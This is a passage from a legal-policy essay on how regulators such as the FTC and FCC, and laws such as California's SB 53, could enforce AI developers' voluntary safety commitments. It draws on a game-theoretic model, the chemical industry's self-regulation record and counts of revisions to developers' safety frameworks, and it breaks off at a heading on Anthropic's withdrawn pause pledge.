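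Facebook's 2012 consent order over broken privacy promises contained no fine. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. Waiting to fine a company until it violates an order may be tolerable when the harm is a privacy breach, because the company has to behave better afterwards. It is much less suitable when the first broken promise could lead to a catastrophe. Many state consumer laws partly fill this gap by allowing penalties for a first violation. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors from ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

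An order can also be too vague to enforce. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" data-security programme. The court objected that the order gave judges no clear standard for deciding whether the company had disobeyed. An order to maintain "robust" AI controls would have the same defect.

### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

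The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC could enforce the Accord by punishing companies that break their commitments, because they made them publicly. Whether it could depends on how the commitments are worded. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, complained that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers of control. The official wrote that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove them false.

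The objection is strong but incomplete. The Accord's closing statement, which The Western Journal reproduced, is that the companies "are committed to doing this". The 3 December timetable then added dates.

| Promise | How firm it is | What the FTC could realistically prove |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls | No agreed measure of "robust" | That a company had no controls, but hardly that they were weak |
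| Internal team and external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A definite act with a date | That the company had hired nobody |
| Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | A date, but each company can set its own standards | That no standards existed |
| Board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to hold it | That the company never tried |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | "Will", but with no date or frequency | That the companies never met |

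Only the second and third promises are specific enough to support a simple case, and even for those, the FTC would need a claim by the company itself. The White House announced the December dates, and a company could argue that officials had described its plans too firmly, so the company's own announcements would be safer evidence.

The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. The Accord helps because its opening paragraph refers to building trust "with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg wrote the next day that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended, which would make it awkward for Meta to argue that nobody relied on them. Still, a person choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care whether its developer has an auditor, while a bank or a hospital is more likely to.

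In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, makes the more basic criticism that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company can therefore promise very little and keep that promise, leaving nothing to correct under deception law.

The external audits may be more useful as evidence than as promises. The FTC can demand the auditors' findings even if the company never publishes them. If an auditor told the board in March that the controls had failed, and the company told customers in April that they worked, the agency would have the basis for an ordinary deception case.

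### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had been under way for months, according to press reports summarised in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). It also covers METR, the research organisation whose list of safety frameworks appeared earlier (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, Capelouto and Gold, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR to analyse safety incidents involving their agents. Investigating an evaluator is a sensible way to get evidence from outside the developers, but it could also make evaluators more cautious about what they put in writing.

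On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). This combination suggests a deception theory, because the agency can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its stock market flotation to investors. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

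Infobae reported that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, and no complaint or settlement was publicly known by early December. The investigation shows that the agency can demand evidence on a large scale within weeks, but not yet that a broken safety promise violates section 5.

Given the FTC's recent history, a deception case is more likely than a broad claim that releasing a risky model is unfair. In 2024 the agency penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, arguing that holding a developer responsible because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr. It has continued to pursue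 companies for allegedly false claims about AI products, according to the consumer protection lawyer Anthony DiResta (*The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

Agents that act for their developer differ from tools that someone else uses. Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right about the logs, the companies will find it harder to present the incidents as uncontrollable accidents.

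### The White House task force

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Axios calls him its co-chair, while Baker Botts calls him a vice chair. The group is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

The group soon went further. After Anthropic disclosed what the group called a "fraudulent" use of government systems, the group announced that all AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them. The announcement resembles a process duty, but its legal basis is unclear because no federal statute imposes a general duty of that kind on AI developers. A company that ignored it might face no specific penalty, but it would offend people who can investigate it or cancel its government contracts.

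The Justice Department has a separate task force, created by a memorandum of 13 October. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, acts as the department's contact with the White House group, and will develop guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). If prosecutors treat a working safety framework as a reason for leniency, developers would have an incentive to follow one, but the guidance would not require them to discuss changes to it with anyone.

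On 3 December, members of the White House task force met the six Accord companies to agree on dates, while the FTC was investigating at least two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Negotiating with companies it is also investigating gives the administration plenty of bargaining power, and no rule limits what it may ask for.

### How the FCC polices good faith

A cable or satellite company generally needs a television station's permission to carry its signal, and usually pays for it. When talks fail, viewers lose the channel. In 1999 Congress required broadcasters to negotiate this permission in good faith, and in 2004 it extended the duty to cable and satellite companies. The FCC drew on American labour law when it wrote its rules, now in section 76.65 of its regulations, and concluded that it should police how the parties negotiate and leave the terms to them.

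The regulation lists nine practices that automatically violate the duty, whatever the party's motives. Six of them would transfer to AI with little change.

| Automatic violation in television talks | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Refusing to negotiate | Refusing to meet the regulator about a planned change |
| Refusing to name a representative who can make binding commitments | Sending policy staff who can only take notes |
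| Refusing reasonable times and places, or delaying unreasonably | Postponing the meeting until after a model's release |
| Refusing to make more than one proposal | Presenting a new framework and declining to discuss any other version |
| Failing to respond to a proposal, with reasons for any rejection | Ignoring a suggested narrower audit |
| Refusing to sign a written agreement setting out what the parties settled | Agreeing to keep a test, then omitting it from the framework |

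The other three concern competition in television. One forbids contracts that stop a party from dealing with others, one restricts joint negotiation by separately owned stations in the same market, and one protects the carriage of certain signals from neighbouring areas.

A party can also complain that the other side acted in bad faith under the totality of the circumstances, even if it did nothing on the list. The FCC has said that some proposals could be outrageous enough to breach this test, but it has been very reluctant to find a breach. In 2007 its staff rejected a complaint by the cable company Mediacom that Sinclair, a large owner of stations, had bargained over price in bad faith. Congress told the FCC in 2014 to review the test, and two years later Wheeler, then chairman, decided that more rules were not needed.

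The list has had more effect. In 2019 AT&T, which then owned the satellite service DirecTV, lost some local stations and complained that their owners would not negotiate properly. FCC staff ruled in November, about five months after the complaint, that the owners had violated several items on the list, including by unreasonably delaying the talks. In September 2020 the FCC proposed fines of $512,228 for each of 18 stations, the most the law allowed, for a total of about $9.2 million. It confirmed the fines the following year.

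Sinclair paid far more in May 2020, when it settled several FCC investigations for $48 million. One concerned good-faith negotiation, but the main one concerned what the company had told the agency about its failed purchase of Tribune Media, so the settlement is a poor guide to the penalty for bad-faith negotiation alone.

Five months is fast compared with the seven years of the George Washington hospital case. The FCC's staff could move quickly because they mostly had to compare dates and emails with a list. But blackouts have remained common because the FCC has concluded that it lacks the power to make a station keep its signal on during a dispute or to order binding arbitration.

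In television disputes, both sides also have a reason to settle, because during a blackout the station loses fees and advertising and the cable company loses subscribers. An AI developer that stops talking to its regulator faces no similar loss unless the statute creates one.

### An agency's toolkit

To judge whether a developer engaged, an agency needs a record of what was proposed and how the developer responded. The statute could require the developer to log its notice of a proposed change, every proposal and reply, the names of the decision-makers, and the date the change took effect. The developer should also have to preserve internal messages from the moment its managers start considering the change. Agencies can define such records broadly. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to report on how they use personal data to set prices and pay, and its definition of a document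 covered chats, employees' own devices, and exchanges with AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude (The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026)). Exchanges with AI systems are relevant here because AI developers' staff may well discuss their real reasons for a change with their company's own models.

Those orders also set a timetable, requiring the companies to confer with the agency within 14 days and answer within 45. An AI statute could similarly give the parties 14 days to hold a first meeting and the developer ten days to reply to each counterproposal. The deadlines should pause while the developer owes documents, because otherwise the developer could use up the period by sending them on the last day.

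The FTC has two main ways to compel information, and an AI agency would need both. The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate particular conduct, and orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to study a whole market without accusing anyone. With a power like section 6(b), an AI agency could ask every developer each year which safeguards it had weakened, and notice changes that no company had reported. According to The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026), a company official must swear to the answers, the recipient can ask to narrow or cancel the order, and if it defaults, daily penalties can build up after a 30-day grace period. Sworn statements of reasons would be particularly useful for an engagement duty, because an executive who would sign a vague blog post may hesitate to swear that cost played no part in the decision.

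When a developer refuses to engage, the agency should be able to order it to do so. After *LabMD*, an order merely to "engage in good faith" would be risky. A better order would set a meeting date, name the documents to produce, require someone who can change the decision to attend, and keep the old safeguard in force until the talks end.

Penalties should rise with the seriousness and persistence of the breach. The FTC's approach is too lenient at the start, and the FCC's maximum of $512,228 would hurt a small television station but not a leading AI company. SB 53's $1 million limit has much the same weakness. A legislature could set a modest fixed sum for a missed deadline, a daily amount for a continuing refusal, and a percentage of turnover for a proven sham. The first two would require little proof beyond the relevant dates. The agency should have to prove a sham in court, because the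 penalty would be large and the finding would depend on people's state of mind.

Someone must also have the right to start a case. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so if it chooses not to act, a misled customer has to rely on other laws. Under the FCC's rules, the injured negotiating party files the complaint, and the agency decides it and keeps control of the fines. This arrangement would suit AI if the developer's counterpart were an auditor or employees' representatives, who would know at once that the developer had stopped answering. It would work badly if the counterpart were the regulator, which would be judging a dispute in which it had taken part, so a separate tribunal or a court should decide those cases.

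Letting any private party sue developers would protect the public if the agency failed to act. But competitors could sue to obtain confidential test results, and developers might write to the regulator with future plaintiffs in mind. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury, which few people would suffer from a missed meeting. A narrower option is to let outsiders ask a court to order the agency to decide a complaint by a deadline, without letting them claim damages.

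### Pressure for unrelated favours

All of these tools would also be useful to an official with other aims. If a duty to "engage" has no defined subject, a regulator could raise a chatbot's political answers, a company's hiring policies or its attitude to a military contract, and treat resistance as bad faith.

There is a real risk that regulators will use their powers to extract unrelated concessions. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of the network company Frontier a day after Verizon promised to end its diversity programmes. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the National Rifle Association alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped dealing with gun groups. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. The Department of Financial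 Services will also house the RAISE Act's new office.

Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm this, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and people at other companies also have to testify. The FTC's policy proposals are better evidence that officials can stretch a flexible law. In July 2026 the agency proposed to treat some undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception. It warned that companies that alter outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could face enforcement (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Critics at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the government may not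 make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

Supporters of an engagement duty can answer that keeping commitments voluntary does not prevent officials from intervening. The Cato Institute, which generally likes the Accord, objects that the Accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. It mentions that the government could use export controls against such a company, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a sign that such latitude is easily abused. A statute could be safer because it can define the subject of the talks and let the developer go to court.

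To offer that protection, the statute would have to let the regulator raise only the commitment under discussion and the safety reasons for changing it. The regulator should make all requests in writing and publish them once any security concerns have passed. A developer should be able to refuse an unrelated request without breaching the duty, and to use the request as a defence if the regulator later accuses it of bad faith. Officials who award contracts or approve mergers should not take part in the talks.

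These limits would not stop a determined president. The FTC is supposed to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, and only Ferguson and one other commissioner voted on the pricing orders of October 2026. The courts can also be slow to help. The gun group won at the Supreme Court six years after it sued, and an appeals court then held that the official was immune from damages. A standstill or a large fine makes a duty to engage more effective, but it also gives an abusive official more to threaten with. The automatic violations are the hardest to abuse, since an official can't easily invent a missed deadline.

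### Talks among competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding for their work, arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to delay their models for safety would be making a similar argument.

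Even talks about technical standards carry some antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep a plastic rival out of its code. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of them stand. Large AI developers could similarly write a safety standard that only a company with thousands of engineers could meet. Baker Botts reports that FTC Chair Ferguson has warned of regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to development.

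The objection applies much more to the Accord than to an engagement duty. The Accord's signatories promised to meet each other and set standards, whereas under the duty each developer would talk separately to its own counterpart. A good-faith duty can even protect competition. The FCC's rules, for example, treat some joint bargaining by separate stations as an automatic violation of that duty. An AI statute could similarly forbid developers from coordinating their positions before meeting the regulator.

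Some antitrust risk would remain if the regulator carried messages between companies. Telling Google that OpenAI would keep a safeguard if Google did the same could help them form an agreement, and an official's presence would not automatically make it legal. But relaying such offers is also how a regulator might deal with developers who refuse to pause because their rivals won't. Congress could resolve this conflict with a narrow exemption for supervised agreements on specified safeguards. The exemption would exclude agreements on prices and customers, and smaller developers would have a right to object. A state can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what the companies do, so just receiving minutes of their meetings would not be enough.

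## Whether a legal duty would make developers promise less

An agency can enforce a promise only if a developer has made one, so developers can avoid enforcement by promising less. If a court can fine a developer for skipping a promised audit, the developer's lawyers may well advise it to promise an audit "where appropriate", or to promise nothing. Critics of legal duties built on voluntary commitments therefore expect fewer and vaguer promises. This objection is weaker against a good-faith engagement duty, because it still lets a developer drop a promise.

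### A race in which companies can promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a game-theoretic model to compare punishing all unsafe development with punishing only companies that broke a promise to be safe.

In the model, two companies race to dominate a market with AI. Each company either always takes safety precautions or always skips them. Precautions cost money and slow a company down, so a company that skips them moves *s* times as fast as one that takes them. In most of the calculations, *s* is 1.5. In each round, the companies share a small income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a far larger prize, which they split if they tie. A company that skips precautions also risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

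With the paper's main settings (a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps, an income of 4 per round and precautions costing 1) and a 60% risk of disaster, the formulas give these average earnings per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe companies each earn 51 per round, which is 50 for half the prize, plus 2 in income, minus 1 for precautions. An unsafe company facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe company would need. That would earn it about 152 per round, but it keeps this only 40% of the time, so it averages about 61. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by being unsafe, yet both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

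The conflict exists only for a middle range of risk. When the prize is large, two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33%. Companies that copy their more successful rivals tend towards safety only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Between the two thresholds, they tend towards unsafe development even though they would do better as a group if they developed safely. Below 33%, both companies gain from taking risks, so a law that punishes all unsafe conduct makes them worse off. A regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe conduct only in the middle range, but it rarely knows how large the risk is early in a technology's development.

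Han and colleagues then let the companies promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it. If a company breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, though a rival that does so may lose some speed too. A company that openly refuses to promise faces no punishment, but companies willing to promise skip their own precautions when their rival refuses.

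The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that copy successful companies and occasionally experiment. At low risk, most companies refused to promise and took risks openly. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, most promised, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most were safe without promising. Punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not a company had promised, did worse. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking that benefited both companies. When it was less effective, much unsafe development remained in the middle range. The option to promise also helped when an institution imposed the punishment, though halving the penalty weakened the effect on safety.

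Companies in the model could always avoid punishment by refusing to promise, which is what the critics predict developers would do. In the middle range, most of them promised anyway, because refusing would have earned them less. At a 60% risk, a company that refuses would earn 61 if its rival stayed cautious, but the rival stops being cautious, so the company earns 31. Two companies that promise and keep their word earn 51 each, less any cost of making the agreement.

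Real developers mostly make their promises to the public, so they lose little by promising less. If Google promises an audit and Meta does not, Meta loses little unless customers or governments treat it differently. OpenAI's framework is somewhat conditional, like the promises in the model, because it lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. But OpenAI has no binding agreement with those competitors, and such an agreement would raise antitrust problems.

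The model also doesn't let companies make vague promises or rewrite them later, so it can't test the critics' prediction about wording. And in the model, a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. At a 20% risk, two unsafe companies together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. If their race carried a single 20% chance of a disaster that harmed outsiders by more than about 106 per round, the expected harm would exceed that gain, and the case for leaving low-risk racing unpunished would disappear.

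### One company's choice of words

The model leaves out vague promises, but an example with invented figures can include one. Suppose a developer is deciding what to promise about outside audits. A specific promise to have every major model audited before release would bring in $10 million of business from cautious customers. A promise to use auditors "where appropriate" would bring in $6 million and is too vague to break. There is a one-in-five chance that an audit will delay an important release and cost the developer $30 million. Otherwise the audits cost almost nothing. If the developer breaks the specific promise, it loses $5 million in goodwill, plus any legal penalty.

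| Penalty for breaking the specific promise | If the audit becomes expensive, the developer | Expected value of the specific promise | The developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breaks the promise and loses $5 million | $9 million | The specific promise |
| $1 million | Breaks it and loses $6 million | $8.8 million | The specific promise |
| $20 million | Breaks it and loses $25 million | $5 million | The vague promise |
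| $40 million | Keeps it at a cost of $30 million | $4 million | The vague promise |

The developer switches to the vague promise once the penalty passes $15 million, but it would keep the specific one only if the penalty exceeded $25 million. With these figures, no penalty gets the developer both to make the specific promise and to keep it when it becomes expensive.

The critics are right that a large penalty would discourage this developer from making the specific promise, but the public would lose less than it seems to. Without the penalty, the developer would make the promise and then break it in the one situation where keeping it required a sacrifice.

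Two of the assumptions largely determine the result. If customers recognized the vague promise as vague and it brought in only $3 million, the developer would make the specific promise even with a $40 million penalty, and would keep it. The same would happen if the chance of an expensive delay were one in ten, because the specific promise would then be worth $7 million. So a high penalty is most likely to discourage specific promises when a company is unsure what they will cost and its customers can't tell them from vague ones, and both conditions are common in AI.

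Suppose instead that an engagement duty requires the developer to spend $3 million on talks before dropping the audit, and that it then loses the same $5 million in goodwill. The specific promise is worth $8.4 million, so the developer still makes it. But it also still drops the audit when it faces the delay, unless the talks produce an alternative that costs it less than $5 million. Because the duty requires little of developers, it deters few promises and prevents few from being broken.

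### Voluntary programmes in other industries

The chemical industry made many safety promises with no legal penalties for breaking them, and researchers have had decades to study the results. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

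The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them choose their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known study of the programme, says a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. These promises were vague even though no law punished companies for breaking them, so removing legal penalties does not guarantee firmer promises.

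King and Lenox used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies mainly on the few companies that joined late or left early, so it has little power to detect an effect. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme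 sped up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Someone who looked only at members' falling emissions would have concluded that the promises worked, so there is good reason to be careful with AI developers' lists of what they have done since signing a commitment.

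In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants over a longer period, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers would be more likely to keep promises about protecting model weights, which they own, than promises about harm to strangers.

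Government programmes have a similar record. In 1991 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by half by 1995, and they reached the target a year early. But the agency measured from 1988, so the total included cuts made before the programme began. The economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that the programme had led participating chemical companies to reduce their releases. In 2007 Khanna and Martina Vidovic took more account of earlier trends and no longer found a significant effect. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) reviewed several such programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms, and found that non-participants had improved by about 8% more than participants.

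*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that help explain such results. Poor performers join to use membership as cover, members promise more than they do, and other companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), written for an Australian government body, had already identified similar weaknesses in Responsible Care and called for a more effective form of regulation.

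Most of these studies test whether promises without penalties work, and only a few test whether penalties deter companies from promising. The most relevant is a 2003 comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes. One of them, in the forest products industry, expelled members that did not comply. More polluting companies were over-represented in Responsible Care but not in the forest products programme. The threat of expulsion seems to have discouraged the companies least likely to keep the promise, as a good penalty should. But this was a single programme, and expulsion from a trade association is milder than a lawsuit by the state.

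### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

If penalties make companies promise less, developers' safety frameworks should have become weaker or vaguer once California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the state could fine companies for breaking them. The best evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, six before the law took effect and six after. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company.

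| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Share of these changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment | 78% | 72% |
| New commitments added | 52 | 121 |

Developers mostly weakened existing commitments in both periods. After the law took effect, they did so slightly less often and added more than twice as many new commitments. But Meta made 57 of the 121 additions, and the figure for the Korean company Naver is too high because only a summary of its earlier framework is public. The counts also do not measure how demanding the new commitments were.

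The two periods cover partly different companies, and those that revised in both went in different directions. Google DeepMind weakened 17 commitments and strengthened seven in its last revision before 2026, then weakened six and strengthened ten in the next. Anthropic weakened 56 and strengthened four in its 2026 revision, a worse balance than in its earlier one. Developers also knew from September 2025 that SB 53 was coming, and some may have adjusted their frameworks before it applied. Zhu does not claim that the law caused any of the changes. He relied heavily on language models for his coding, and no other person independently checked it. At most, these figures give no sign of a general retreat.

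Some commitments became vaguer, but this began before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve developers' frameworks in the month before SB 53 applied and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. Developers already had commercial and technical reasons to keep their options open before anyone could fine them.

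The clearest sign of legal caution is that Anthropic now keeps two documents. It uses one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published this framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law. The other, the older *Responsible Scaling Policy*, remains what Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy" and may go further than the law requires. The policy states that Anthropic will handle differing legal requirements in "separate documents".

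This arrangement lets a company publish ambitious promises in one place and enforceable ones in another. It could be a sensible way to stop lawyers from diluting the ambitious document. It could also mean that California cannot penalise the company for breaking its best-known promises, although a false statement about them might still break the law. Zhu found that Anthropic had also moved some commitments in the other direction, shifting those on security audits from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework. The framework's history is difficult to check because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of the four versions and left only its own list of the changes.

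### Keeping promises specific

A legislature can prevent developers from staying silent by requiring every large developer to publish commitments, as SB 53 does. This requirement is necessary but achieves little, because a vague promise already served the developer in the example above better than silence.

The legislature could therefore require minimum content. Stelling and colleagues provide some evidence that developers could meet a higher standard than they do. They scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%. A statute could require practices that at least one developer has already adopted, which would make it hard for the others to call them impossible. The gap was widest for governance, such as who decides and who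 checks. Companies can borrow governance practices from other industries without new science.

Requiring minimum content has drawbacks besides the risk of locking in outdated tests. Companies may treat the minimum as all they need to promise and put anything better in a voluntary document. If legislators copy the industry's best practice into law, a developer might hesitate to publish an expensive new safeguard that the law could soon stop it from dropping. But it might also welcome such a law, since its rivals would then have to pay for the same safeguard.

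California has yet to decide how detailed the frameworks under SB 53 should be. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats this as one of the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. (Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.)

Protecting honest revision would give careful companies less reason to avoid written commitments, because they could change a safeguard after learning something new. This protection requires telling honest revision from quiet weakening, which is currently difficult. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did so more often for weakened commitments (70%) than for strengthened ones (52%). Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether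 it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in addition to giving the justification SB 53 requires.

Such a list would give a regulator an agenda for the talks under an engagement duty. But if the duty applies only to weakening safeguards, a developer may prefer not to add a new one, knowing it will have to consult before removing it. The law could let a developer label a new safeguard as a trial that lapses after a year unless the company renews it. To prevent developers from labelling everything a trial, the exception would have to exclude safeguards already in the framework.

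A statute could also set large penalties for lying and for failing to meet a required minimum, but impose only a duty to engage over anything the developer promised beyond that minimum. A company would then risk little by promising more, and the public could still rely on the minimum.

### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

How much it matters if developers promise less depends partly on what the promises are for. Some see them as a way to learn what a law should require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. In December 2025 it added that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later it dropped its own unilateral pledge to pause. It explained that decision at length, but by Zhu's count its account did not clearly identify 58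 of the revision's 86 material changes. Most of those changes were in the voluntary policy, where SB 53's duty to justify a change may not apply.

Ziosi also calls SB 53 a first step that should not be the last, because disclosure gives later legislators better evidence about risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar strategy of starting with transparency to avoid freezing a useful technology. The Hugging Face attack supplied some of that evidence about risks. Chen reported that OpenAI then requested a stronger law, which would make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security. But legislators who start with disclosure and strengthen the law later may still end up requiring little more than companies were already willing to do.

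Others want voluntary commitments to make legislation unnecessary. In September 2026, while California's governor was considering new AI bills, company executives met President Trump to endorse a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to the law firm WilmerHale's article in Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Supporters can argue that companies understand the technology best and can change their rules faster than a legislature can.

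They get less support from Han and colleagues' paper than the "escape from over-regulation" in its title may suggest. Every promise in the paper's model carries a penalty for breaking it, and the Accord has none. The model better supports letting companies choose whether to promise and then enforcing any promises they make.

The chemical industry's experience fits both views. Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe, and the chemical manufacturers' association originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation. Yet its Responsible Care programme became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that an industry representative told critics that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required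 outside verification.

King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and forums where members can negotiate new rules. An engagement duty would provide something like the forum, but the pressure and the checks would have to come from elsewhere. Responsible Care took about thirteen years to add outside verification, and AI developers replace their leading models several times a year.

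## One withdrawn commitment under five legal regimes

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Both versions are public, so the case is convenient for comparing what different legal regimes would have required. The comparison is illustrative and is not a finding that Anthropic broke any law.

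### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

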